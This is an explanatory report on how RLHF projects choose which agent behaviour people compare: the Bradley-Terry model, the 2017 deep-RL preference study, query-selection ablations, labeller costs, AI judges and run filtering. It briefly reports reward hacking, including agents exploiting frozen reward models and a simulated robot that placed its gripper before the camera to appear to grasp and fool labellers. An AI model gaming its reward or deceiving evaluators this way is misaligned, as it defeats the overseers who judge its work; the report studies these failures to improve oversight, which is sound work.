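# Selecting the moments of an agent's behaviour that people are asked to compare

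## How human comparisons become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a formula that returns a number after every action, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the formula. Anyone can see whether a robot has scrambled an egg, but defining a scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensor readings is very hard. RLHF replaces the formula with a reward model. People look at pairs of recorded samples of the system's behaviour and pick the better one, the model learns to predict their picks, and its output serves as the reward.

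The method first worked at scale on simulated robots and Atari games and became famous with ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one component of post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. The other components are instruction tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

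People can watch only a small part of what an agent does, so a person or program has to choose which runs, moments and pairs to show them. That choice affects the reward model learned from their comparisons.

### A hopping robot and its vocabulary

Gymnasium's *Hopper* documentation describes a standard practice robot, a two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a leg and one foot. In the current version, the agent receives an observation of 11 numbers every 0.008 seconds, including the torso's height, the joint angles and various speeds. It returns an action of three numbers, the torques at its three hinges. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its **policy**, which training changes. A **trajectory** is the full record of what the agent observed and did at each step of one run. A Hopper trajectory can last 1,000 steps, or eight seconds of simulated time.

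A **segment** is a continuous part of a trajectory. A **labeller**, a person who judges recorded behaviour for training, sees it as a short clip. A **query** is one question put to a labeller, usually which of two segments is better. The **reward model** is a function that scores behaviour, and engineers fit it to the labellers' answers. In most current work it is a neural network. For the Hopper, it takes an observation and an action and returns a number.

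The **pool** is all the recorded behaviour from which queries can be drawn. It is always far larger than the **labelling budget**, the labeller time or number of queries available to a project. Suppose the pool holds 100 full-length Hopper runs of 1,000 steps each, and a segment lasts 60 steps. Each run contains 941 possible segments, so the pool contains 94,100, which form about 4.4 billion possible pairs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained this robot on 700 human answers. The **selection rule** is the procedure for choosing those hundreds of queries from the billions of possible pairs.

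### From an answer to a reward

A comparison carries less information than a score out of ten, but *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which people found relative judgements easier and made them more consistently. Part of the reason is that a scorer has to remember an absolute scale, and the scale drifts.

A statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the answers to the rewards. Add up the reward model's output over all the steps of the first segment and call the sum $R_1$; do the same for the second and call it $R_2$. The probability that a labeller prefers the first segment is then

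$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

where $\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2$ means "the labeller prefers segment 1 to segment 2". With summed rewards of 2.0 and 1.0 the formula gives 0.73, so the labeller should pick the first segment about 73 times in 100. A gap of 3 raises the figure to 0.95, and equal sums give 0.5. Elo ratings in chess work in the same way: the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

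The model is still widely used for language models, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the method's statistics by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026). The labeller compares two whole responses to the same prompt, with the prompt replacing the observation and each response replacing the action. Some versions, including the one used by Bewley and colleagues, also divide the gap by a temperature, a number that represents how erratic the labellers are. At a temperature of 2, the same gap of 1.0 predicts only 62 picks in 100.

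The predicted probability depends only on the gap between the sums. Sums of 102.0 and 101.0 give 0.73 again, so no number of comparisons can determine the zero point of the reward, and engineers set it by convention. Liu and colleagues work through the case in which the reward is a weighted sum of features of the behaviour. Fitting the weights then amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two samples' features, so whatever the samples have in common cancels. If the Hopper stands equally upright throughout both clips, the labeller's answer gives no information about how much standing upright is worth, and more pairs like that would not help. The rule for selecting pairs therefore limits what the reward model can learn, however careful the labellers are.

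To fit the reward model, engineers minimise the cross-entropy loss. For each answered query, take the probability that the model assigned to the answer the labeller actually gave, take its logarithm, reverse the sign, and add the results up over all queries:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\,\sigma^2,\,\mu)} \Big[\, \mu(1)\,\log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu(2)\,\log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1) \Big]$$

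Here $\mu$ records the answer by giving the preferred segment a weight of 1 and the other 0, or each segment 0.5 for a tie. In the example above, picking the first segment adds 0.31 to the loss, and picking the second adds 1.31. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss, which widens the gap between the segments' predicted rewards if the labeller picked the first and narrows or reverses it if they picked the second.

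Each answer constrains a sum of rewards over many steps but does not show which step led to the preference. The network has to learn this from many segments in which similar steps appear alongside different ones. The review *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) calls it a general challenge to trace a preference over trajectories back to the states and actions that matter most.

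### The 2017 study

Before 2017, researchers had trained agents on preferences only for small problems. Most earlier systems assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features, and some asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to know whether the method would work with deep neural networks, both on robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and on raw images from video games. Abdelkareem and colleagues credit the study as the first to represent the reward with a deep network, and note that comparing segments was less work for the labeller than comparing full trajectories.

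The system runs three processes at once:

1. The policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the total reward that the current reward model assigns.
2. The selection rule takes pairs of segments from those trajectories and sends them to a labeller.
3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to the answers collected so far.

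The three processes run asynchronously. Trajectories pass from the first to the second, answers from the second to the third, and updated reward-model parameters from the third back to the first. The reward therefore changes while the policy is training, so the team preferred policy-gradient algorithms, which cope fairly well with a changing reward.

The labeller saw two clips of 1 to 2 seconds and could answer left, right, tie, or can't tell. The system split the weight of a tie evenly between the two clips and dropped every "can't tell". The few lines of instructions for the Hopper gave first priority to the robot's centre moving to the right. If two clips were roughly equal on that, the one with the higher centre won. People sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better, so the team assumed a 10 per cent chance that any answer was random. This caps the predicted probability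 at 0.95, so one careless click cannot produce an enormous loss.

For most of the experiments, the team used tasks that already had a reward function and hid it from the agent. They used the hidden function to evaluate the results and to drive a synthetic labeller, a program that always prefers the segment with the higher true reward. To keep the reward hidden, they also blacked out the score on the Atari screens and stopped the robots' runs from ending when the robot fell, because the agent could have learned from those endings that falling is bad.

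On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human queries per task brought the agents close to the level of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. The exception was a four-legged robot called Ant, where human answers worked better than synthetic ones, apparently because the instruction to prefer a robot that stands upright was a helpful hint. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The team guesses that the learned reward is easier to learn from because it gives credit to behaviour that usually comes before success.

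People answered 5,500 queries for each of seven Atari games, and the results were more mixed. On most games human labels worked about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as a synthetic run that used 40 per cent fewer labels. In Enduro, a driving game, the human-trained agent beat the same algorithm trained on the real score, because labellers rewarded any progress towards passing a car while the game rewards only the pass itself. In Qbert the human-trained agent never got past the first level, and the team suspected that short clips were too confusing to judge. Each human-feedback result comes from a single run, and one of the researchers labelled two of the robot tasks, so small differences between human and synthetic labels deserve little weight.

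Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds on average to answer a query, so each experiment needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) say in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's account for general readers, that a person has to review around 0.1 per cent of the agent's behaviour. The share was higher in the Atari experiments, where 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips came to 275,000 steps, about half a per cent of a run of 50 million.

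The best-known result came from a task with no built-in reward. One of the researchers taught the Hopper to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, by answering about 900 queries in under an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) adds that the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time. According to the same post, the team also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand for the backflip, and the flip it produced was less elegant. The team used 800 queries to train the Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, to move forward on one leg, and roughly 1,300 to train an Enduro driver to stay level with other cars instead of passing them.

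### How the study chose its queries

The reward model in these experiments consisted of three networks, whose outputs the system normalised and averaged. Each network trained on its own random sample of the answers, drawn with replacement, so each sample left out some answers and repeated others. The networks' predictions agreed where there was plenty of data but could differ elsewhere.

The selection rule sampled ten times as many candidate pairs as the labeller would see, had each network predict which clip in every pair a person would prefer, and kept the tenth of the pairs on which the predictions varied most. Suppose the three networks put the chance that a labeller prefers the left clip at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The variance is high, so the pair goes to the labeller. If all three predictions are 0.5, the variance is zero and the pair is not sent, even though the networks give each clip an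 equal chance of being preferred. Networks trained on nearly the same answers can also make the same error, in which case the rule skips a pair that would have exposed it.

The team called the rule a crude approximation and tested it by ablation, removing one component at a time and retraining. On some tasks, pairs picked at random led to better agents than pairs picked by disagreement. The ablations used only synthetic labels, 700 per robot task over five runs and 5,500 per game over about three, so they tested the rule with a labeller who is never confused or tired. A real labeller may find the contested pairs harder to judge, which could make the rule perform even worse, but the study did not measure this.

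In a sequel from the same laboratories, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) found that choosing clips by disagreement did no better than uniform sampling and slowed the reward model's updates, so they picked clips at random. They still thought that choosing by uncertainty was right in principle. The 2017 team had thought so too, and would have preferred to rank queries by the expected value of the information in the answer. Later papers, including *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), have kept looking for better measures.

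The timing of the queries made a much clearer difference. In another ablation, the team gathered all the labels at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played endless volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that were not in the early clips, where the reward model has to extrapolate. Leike and colleagues explain that the reward model can overestimate the reward in these situations, which gives the agent an incentive to seek them out.

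Ibarz and colleagues ran a sharper version of this test. They took finished reward models from successful runs, froze them and trained new agents from scratch. The finished models did not help significantly in any game, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye the new agents did far worse, with their predicted reward rising while their true score fell. When labelling continued during training, such exploits of the reward model did not last, because the labeller began to see clips of them as soon as the agent used them regularly. Two studies with different learning algorithms thus found that labelling has to continue as the policy changes, and neither found a reliable gain from choosing pairs by disagreement.

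Another of the 2017 ablations compared training the reward model to predict comparisons with training it to predict total scores. Predicting comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varies so much there. On Atari, neither method was consistently better.

### Clip length and cost

Christiano and colleagues also tried single frames in place of clips on the robot tasks, and would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. In general, longer clips were more useful to the reward model per clip but less useful per frame. How much the model learns per second of a labeller's time also depends on how long people take to view each clip. Labellers took a while to work out what was going on in very short clips, so shortening them further saved almost no time. Beyond a certain length, viewing time grew roughly in proportion to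 clip length. The team therefore tried to use the shortest clips in that proportional range, and settled on 1.5 seconds for the robot tasks and 1.7 for Atari. In the Atari games, longer clips were often also easier to judge because they gave more context.

According to a footnote in the study, about 5,000 Atari labels took roughly five hours and cost about 36 dollars at the US minimum wage. The computing for the same run, a day on a rented machine with one graphics processor, cost about 25 dollars. The team concluded that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns. That conclusion applies to minimum-wage labellers who can judge a clip of Pong after five minutes' practice, but not to judgements that need a programmer or a doctor, whose time costs many times more. In 2017, Leike and colleagues already thought that several hundred to several thousand pairs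 would be too many for real-world problems.

### What a selection rule has to settle

"Selection rule" covers several separate choices: which run to draw from, which moment in the run, which segments to pair, how much context to show around them, and when in training to ask. The 2017 study focused on pairing and timing and handled the other choices more or less by default.

The system drew its queries from whatever trajectories the policy had produced, without screening for unusual, failed or suspicious runs. Within a run, it sampled fixed-length segments and did not look for the moment when the paddle missed the ball. A clip of the decisive second was as likely to become a candidate as a clip of the robot lying on its back, though the disagreement rule could then favour one of them.

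The two segments in a pair generally began from different states, because the team did not assume that it could reset the simulator to an arbitrary point. A labeller might have to compare a robot that starts in mid-air with one that starts on the ground, so the comparison reflects both what the agent did and where it started. Comparisons of language model responses mostly avoid this problem, because both responses answer the same prompt.

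The contractors were instructed to judge only what they saw in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got there, including whether it had more lives left. This keeps answers quick and consistent, but the answers miss anything that depends on earlier events or shows up later. The camera's view can also hide information. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. Labellers approved of it until the team added thick white lines to the scene that made depth visible.

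The labelling schedule was designed to make the reward model decent from the start while leaving some labels for the new states that a better policy would reach. For the robots, a quarter of all comparisons came from a policy with random parameters, before any training, and for Atari the first 500 did. The rate of queries then fell steadily during training. With human labellers, the schedule held only approximately because contractors worked at uneven rates. The team suspected that this concentrated the labels in narrow parts of the agent's experience and partly explained why human answers sometimes did worse than synthetic ones.

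## Why labeller attention is the scarce resource

The contractors who judged clips of the Hopper in 2017 needed a few seconds per query and almost no special knowledge. Judging a language-model agent that repairs software or researches a question on the web takes a qualified person much of an hour. If that person's time limits a project, the rule for selecting comparisons largely determines how much the project can learn. If something else limits the project, better selection does little beyond saving some money.

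### Attention and the number of labels

**Labeller attention** is the time people spend judging recorded behaviour while they are competent to judge it and still concentrating. Projects pay for hours and count labels, but both can increase without any increase in attention.

Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals to train AI models for the large laboratories, makes its contractors install time-tracking software. One reason, according to a spokeswoman cited in Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, is that the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique the AI. A project that only counted labels would have included the ones these contractors produced with AI.

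Labels can also be unreliable when labellers work honestly. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 graduate students in computer science practised on 100 runs, then read long failed runs and marked the step at which each one went wrong. When two students marked the same run, they chose the same step in 40.3 per cent of pairs and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1 per cent. Naming one step is harder than saying which of two runs is better, so these figures probably overstate the disagreement to expect from comparisons. Still, many of the 1,343 labels the students submitted were unsound, and two experts had to review the disagreements.

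Agreement was much higher in *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents. Two people annotated every failed run, and their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94. But both annotators were correcting the same draft by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so they would tend to agree wherever they left it unchanged.

### The bottleneck argument

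A resource is the bottleneck when an extra dollar spent on it improves the result more than an extra dollar spent on anything else. The case for labeller attention rests on five premises:

1. Agents produce behaviour faster than people can watch it.
2. A two-way answer carries at most one bit of information.
3. Judging a long run takes long reading.
4. Care declines over a session.
5. People able to judge expert work are few and costly.

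The safest claim is that agents produce behaviour faster than people can label it. The backflipping Hopper gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience during less than an hour of labelling, and a laboratory can run many copies of an agent at once. *Failure as a Process* covers 1,794 runs with more than 63,000 steps, and describes annotating them by hand alone as prohibitively expensive. Budgets limit machine readers too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) used a separate instance of Claude to read each run from start to finish, and the study's budget covered 96 records. But people don't need to watch more behaviour just because agents produce more of it. If a thousand runs all fail in the same way, reading a few is enough.

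The limit of one bit follows from information theory. If a labeller picks the first segment with probability $p$, the answer carries

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. That comes to 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5, 0.84 when it is 0.73 and 0.29 when it is 0.95. An answer that everyone could have predicted is worth little, even if it took an hour to produce.

Mistakes reduce the information a label can carry. If a labeller errs with probability $e$ whichever segment is better, each answer carries at most $1 - H(e)$ bits about which segment is better. The 2017 team's allowance for random answers amounts to an error rate of 5 per cent, which gives a maximum of 0.71 bits. At 25 per cent the maximum is 0.19 bits, so a project needs nearly four careless labels to match one careful label. This is the main reason to count labellers' attention rather than the number of labels.

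Setting ties aside, the 700 answers that trained the Hopper contained at most 700 bits, or fewer than 90 bytes. They contained so little because each question asked only for a preference, and someone who has read a whole run can report far more. For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), annotators found 841 errors in 148 runs and recorded the place, type, evidence and severity of each. Professionals also write scoring guides, which developers use both to teach models and to evaluate their responses. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares this work to designing a bar exam. The premise that each answer gives at most one bit therefore supports the argument only where a project asks for comparisons.

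Deshpande and colleagues report that their four annotators, who had experience in software engineering and debugging, took an average of 40 minutes to mark every error in a run on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, and 30 minutes for a run on GAIA, a set of research questions. Four rounds of checking brought the totals to about 120 and 110 minutes. Marking every error takes longer than picking the better of two runs, so 40 minutes is probably too high an estimate for a comparison.

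Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) report a lower figure in *AgentHorizon*. They hired a contractor to check whether recordings of desktop work satisfied an instruction, and the reviewers covered 850 items in 212.5 hours. That is exactly 15 minutes each, which looks more like a standard allowance than a measurement. The recordings total 166 hours, or about 12 minutes each, so checking the work took slightly longer than doing it. Comparing two runs would then take from half an hour to 80 minutes and yield at most one bit of information.

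Looking only at the end of a run is quicker but can mislead. In one of the recordings, an agent made a logo in two graphics programs over 115 steps. The instruction asked for a triangular accent, but the result has a pentagon. The recolouring and the export went as requested, so the finished picture looks plausible. A reviewer who knew where to look could have checked the shape from a few frames. Tools can shorten the search somewhat. *Annotrace* (2026) presents a workbench that breaks a run into nested steps and has a language model annotate them before a person does.

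The premise that labellers become less careful as they work has the weakest support of the five. Anyone who has marked exam papers will find it plausible, but agreement rates like those of *LongRCA Bench* pool all the labels, so they can't show whether labels from the fifth hour were worse than those from the first. The argument loses little without this premise, because careless and dishonest labels already make an hour of attention cost more than an hour's pay. Fatigue would increase that cost further.

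### What expert labellers earn

Most public figures for expert pay trace back to Mercor, and headlines tend to mix its averages with the highest advertised rates. Fortune (2026) took an average from the company's website in January, and Dagens PS, a Swedish business site, took one from its page for experts in September. *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, relays another that Mercor gave at about the same time. The other two in the table come directly from Mercor.

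| Date in 2026 | Average hourly pay at Mercor | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January | $86 | Fortune |
| Late July | more than $95 | Mercor |
| September | about $105 | Al Bayan |
| September | $111 | Dagens PS |
| Mid-November | $90 | Mercor |

In September the company's chief executive, Brendan Foody, also gave an average of around $125, according to Dagens PS. The three averages for that month differ by as much as $20, so the drop to $90 in November may reflect a different way of counting or a different mix of projects rather than a pay cut. About $100 an hour is a fair summary for the year.

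The best-known pay rates for experts who train AI models are maximums. In October, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report on advertisements offering up to $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 to software engineers. Al Bayan mentions up to $350 for a psychiatry expert at Mercor and up to $1,000 for venture capital partners at Surge AI, a competitor. Mercor's ordinary range for lawyers in September was much lower, at $60 to $150, and its range for doctors was $110 to $250. One Italian lawyer said his legal assignments started at about $80.

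Pay also varies widely between companies. *The AI Training Rate Card*, by AITraining.jobs, compiles rates from public job boards. Between 7 November and 4 December 2026, companies' median advertised rates for roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. These advertised rates don't show how many hours anyone worked at them.

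Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* puts the average for all AI trainers at $31 an hour in early 2026, about a third of what the experts in the table earn. Sacra, an investment research site, estimates that contractors get 60 to 70 per cent of Mercor's gross revenue, so a laboratory would pay between $157 and $183 for work that earns an expert $110.

### The cost of human data and the cost of compute

A judgement that takes an expert forty minutes of reading costs $73 at $110 an hour, about ten thousand times as much as a label for an Atari run in 2017. Higher wages explain a factor of roughly 15, and the rest comes from the longer time each judgement takes. The Atari labels cost less than a cent each, and all the labels for a run cost only somewhat more than the computing, which doesn't suggest that attention was especially scarce then.

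Whether human data now costs more than compute depends heavily on what one counts. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would have cost to pay people to write the training text for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed a writing speed of 30 words a minute and a wage of $3.85 an hour, which comes to about $2.1 billion for a trillion words. The text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times more than training the models, even though the wage is far below what most writers would accept.

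The calculation is hypothetical, because developers mostly did not pay the people who wrote that text. It also covers the raw text used in the first stage of training, rather than judgements of a model's behaviour. It is better evidence for a moral and legal claim about compensation than for any claim about labelling budgets.

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang added up the estimated 2024 revenues of labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, and compared the total with the computing cost of the final training runs of leading models released that year, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B. The revenues were about 3.1 times the computing cost.

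That ratio overstates the human side because the numerator includes the companies' work for every customer, while the denominator leaves out experiments, failed runs and the cost of building data centres. Epoch AI used a wider definition when it estimated the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and attributed 47 to 67 per cent to hardware, 29 to 49 per cent to research staff and 2 to 6 per cent to energy. It did not list labelling separately, so the two estimates can't be compared directly.

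Zhu and Kang add two smaller cases. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, cost about $500,000 in compute and was trained on about 140,000 samples. At an assumed $100 per human-made sample, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times the compute. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, used $360 of compute and 600 annotations, which Zhu and Kang value at $60,000. They note that the data would still cost more than the compute if their prices were ten times too high. That is correct, but the MiniMax estimate also assumes that people made the samples, and its developers may have generated many of them with another model.

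The evidence shows that expert data is a major expense, but it is too rough to show that it is the largest. None of it isolates the cost of reading agent runs.

### A worked budget

Suppose a project has 1,000 agent runs and pays its experts $110 an hour. The experts could read every run in full, at the 40 minutes per run that Deshpande and colleagues measured for coding runs, or judge one chosen moment in each run, at an assumed 3 minutes each.

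| | Whole runs | One moment per run |
|---|---|---|
| Time per run | 40 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Total time | 667 hours | 50 hours |
| Experts' pay | about $73,000 | $5,500 |
| Cost to the customer, using Sacra's percentages | $105,000 to $122,000 | $7,900 to $9,200 |

Judging chosen moments is 13 times cheaper, before counting the cost of finding them. If an expert has to search for the moment, the saving disappears once the search takes 37 minutes per run. At 20 minutes, the total is $42,000, which is a smaller saving. If a program searches instead, the search becomes a computing cost, and the program has to find the moment, which trained students often could not agree on.

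It also leaves out context, since three minutes may not be enough to understand the task, what the agent knew at that point and why the step mattered. If the query compares two continuations from a fork, the project has to generate the second one, because the original run contains only the first. Labellers also don't judge anything that went wrong elsewhere in the run.

The full reading buys more than 1,000 verdicts. The annotators of *TRAIL* found about eight errors in each coding run, so $73 of reading would come to roughly $9 per located error, against $5.50 per chosen moment. The team deliberately gave its coding agent awkward constraints that encourage errors, so most projects would find fewer. Even so, the advantage of choosing moments depends heavily on whether people who read whole runs can report everything they noticed or only which run was better.

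### AI judges

Language models can judge runs too, and they do well on the easy ones. Lù and colleagues tested eleven models on recordings of people doing pairs of similar desktop tasks. They swapped the instructions within pairs, so that a recording showed competent work on a slightly different task from the one requested. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of valid runs accepted and the share of invalid runs rejected. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50 per cent.

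The best judge scored 96.0 per cent on the 683 easier cases, and many others scored above 90. On the 528 harder cases, the best score was 80.9 per cent, from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which used a coding tool to look through the screenshots. It rejected 90.0 per cent of the invalid runs but accepted only 71.8 per cent of the valid ones. Part of the gap between the easier and harder cases is by design, because the team sorted them by how often three other models judged them correctly.

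The damage depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a project keeps only the runs that this judge accepts. If half of all runs are valid, 88 per cent of the accepted runs will be valid. If only one run in ten is valid, the share falls to 44 per cent, and most of the runs the agent learns from are invalid. Agents seldom succeed at hard tasks, which are also the tasks where a project would most like to do without experts.

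Judges had particular trouble recognising unwanted side effects. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, passed a run in which a project update went to the wrong Slack channel. Giving a model tools to inspect the recording did not reliably help. GPT-5.5 improved from 68.6 to 80.9 per cent, but the open model Qwen 3.6 27B dropped from 77.6 to 70.4 per cent.

Human reviewers also had difficulty with this material. They could not resolve their concerns about 327 of the 850 recordings meant to show correct work, and the team dropped those from the set of valid runs. The team did not measure how often independent reviewers agree, so it is unknown how far 80.9 per cent is from what a person would score.

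Models find it harder to locate an error than to give a verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models that Deshpande and colleagues tested in 2025, got both the place and the type of the errors right only 11 per cent of the time. Laboratories have since replaced those models, and by 2026 some researchers were letting a model annotate everything. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, every record fitted the required format, but the model rated its own confidence as high for only 38 records, medium for 55 and low for 2. In *Failure as a Process*, people checked every label the model drafted, on the grounds that even strong models often misjudge code.

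These tests cover office software, programming and web research, so they don't show whether an AI judge would agree with a lawyer about a contract or with a doctor about a treatment. Mercor lists Gemini 4 Argon at the top, with 27.4 per cent, on a benchmark of 1,749 legal tasks that attorneys built for the legal AI company Harvey. Checking work is often easier than doing it, so a low score doesn't prove that a model would be a bad judge, but it isn't a good reason to leave the judging to a model either.

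### Rewards that a program can check

Some tasks need no judge. A program can run a coding agent's tests or compare a mathematical answer with the correct one, and can do so for a million attempts at little cost. As a result, a large part of post-training no longer relies on labellers.

People still have to write the tasks and the automatic checks. willdepue's *A Stargate for Data* claims that human experts already make a large fraction of the hard tasks for reinforcement learning. If so, automatic checking moves expert attention from judging runs to designing tasks. This saves a lot of attention, because experts can reuse one good check for every later attempt instead of judging each run separately.

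Scripted checks have gaps too. Lù and colleagues point out that scripts are hard to specify when a task has several valid outcomes. For example, two correct spreadsheets can list their rows in different orders, and two good logos needn't be identical. A script that inspects only the final file will miss a message the agent sent to the wrong people along the way. For work like this, the choice is between a person, an AI judge and an incomplete check.

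### Whether the workforce can grow

Mercor's figures for 2026 suggest that plenty of experts are willing to join as demand grows. Its daily payouts roughly doubled from about $2 million in January to $4 million in late July, while its average hourly rate rose from $86 to a little over $95. Dividing payouts by the rate gives about 23,000 paid hours a day in January and 42,000 in July. Hours therefore rose by about 80 per cent and pay by about a tenth. If experts were scarce, growing demand would mostly have pushed up their pay. This is only a rough indication, because the company rounds its figures and has an interest in looking large.

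Foody told Advisor Perspectives that he wants to grow Mercor's contractor base, then about 30,000 people, "by many orders of magnitude". Three orders of magnitude would be 30 million people. According to Dagens PS, he puts demand at three to four times what Mercor can supply. Mercor says human expertise, not compute, is the bottleneck in automating work, but it has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells human expertise.

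The supply of labellers may be easiest to expand where extra labellers matter least. Al Bayan reports that projects in a specialty shrink once the model has learned the skill, and cites a speech and language consultant whose corrections a model learned within weeks. Demand then shifts to work that models still do badly, which fewer people are qualified to judge. A company can hire another thousand lawyers much faster than another thousand specialists in one area of condensed matter physics.

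If labellers read every run in full, at 40 minutes a run, even one of the largest labelling companies could read only 63,000 runs a day with its present workforce. That would take all 42,000 hours it pays for each day.

### When attention is the bottleneck

Labeller attention is the bottleneck when a verdict depends on what happened during a long run, no program can check it, AI judges miss the errors that matter, and few people know the field. An agent that researches a legal question and drafts a memo meets all four conditions. Reading one of its runs may cost $73, and if producing the run cost a dollar or two, the project will have far more runs than it can afford to judge.

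Labeller attention is not the bottleneck when anyone can judge a clip in seconds, as with the Hopper, when a reliable test suite can check the result, or when AI judges are accurate enough for the use and their mistakes do little harm. In those cases, compute, the supply of good tasks or the learning algorithm is more likely to limit progress, and labelling more cleverly will not help much.

Many projects use a test suite to catch most failures, an AI judge for the rest, and people for the doubtful cases. They need fewer expert hours, but the experts get the difficult cases, so each hour may yield fewer confident answers than average.

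## Filtering whole runs before anyone reads them

**Filtering** selects which runs people might read, before anyone picks moments within them. Later steps cannot draw a segment or a query from a run that has been filtered out. Projects filter because an expert can need 40 minutes to read a single run.

The least controversial filters remove broken recordings. Before anyone looked at the runs for *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge computer-use agents, a program removed those with network failures, frozen software or websites that kept blocking bots. Otherwise, labellers would have blamed the agent for a lost connection. Choosing among runs that recorded properly is harder.

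### What a filter can go by

The baseline is random sampling, which gives every run the same chance of selection, so the sample has roughly the same mix of good, bad and dull runs as the pool. Any other filter is worth using only if it yields more useful runs per hour of reading than random sampling, which is easy when most of the pool is dull. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026), a study of duties that coding agents leave unfulfilled, started from 5,684 valid runs, most of which contained nothing relevant to safety. The team filtered those out, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol annotate the rest, and passed 360 candidates, about 6 per cent of the valid runs, to human reviewers.

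A project can also sample at random within groups. For each combination of model and harness (the software that runs the model and gives it tools), *Harness-Bench* (2026) took 20 runs with full marks and 60 without, spread over bands of scores, and recorded each run's probability of selection. An analyst can later use those probabilities to correct for the uneven sampling. If failed runs were three times as likely to be selected as successful ones, giving each failed run a third of the weight of a successful one recovers the proportions of the pool.

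An outcome filter keeps runs according to how they ended, for instance those that failed their tests. A length filter selects runs by their number of steps or messages. Length is a rough indicator of trouble. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) cites a comparison by Majgaonkar and colleagues in which longer and more variable runs were often associated with failure. Very short runs can also be useless because they contain too little behaviour to judge. When Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured the habits of 80 language models in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, they dropped runs of fewer than five steps and balanced the numbers of successes and failures where they could. These and several other filters reduced 345,667 runs to 27,803. The study collected no preferences, but its filters would suit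 a project that did.

Other filters use the content of the run. A program can search the text for signs of trouble, such as an error message or a customer repeating a request, without understanding the task. Or a model can score every run, but this takes computation each time and passes on the model's mistakes. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that traces failures to their causes, ranked runs by how uncertain a small classifier was about them. After training on 300 labelled runs chosen this way, the classifier reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.65. It needed 400 randomly chosen runs to reach the same score, but this advantage disappeared as the labelled set grew.

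### Behavioural signs without a model

Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026), in *Signals*, tested whether simple rules can pick out the runs worth reading. Their rules attach markers that describe what happened in a run and do not rate its quality. The markers fall into three families:

- **Interaction** signs come from the conversation. They cover misalignment (the user rephrases a request, corrects the agent or repeats a constraint), stagnation (the agent gives nearly the same answer again), disengagement (the user asks for a human or gives up) and satisfaction (the user says thanks or confirms that something worked).
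- **Execution** signs come from the log of the agent's actions. They cover failures, such as a tool call that returns nothing usable, and loops.
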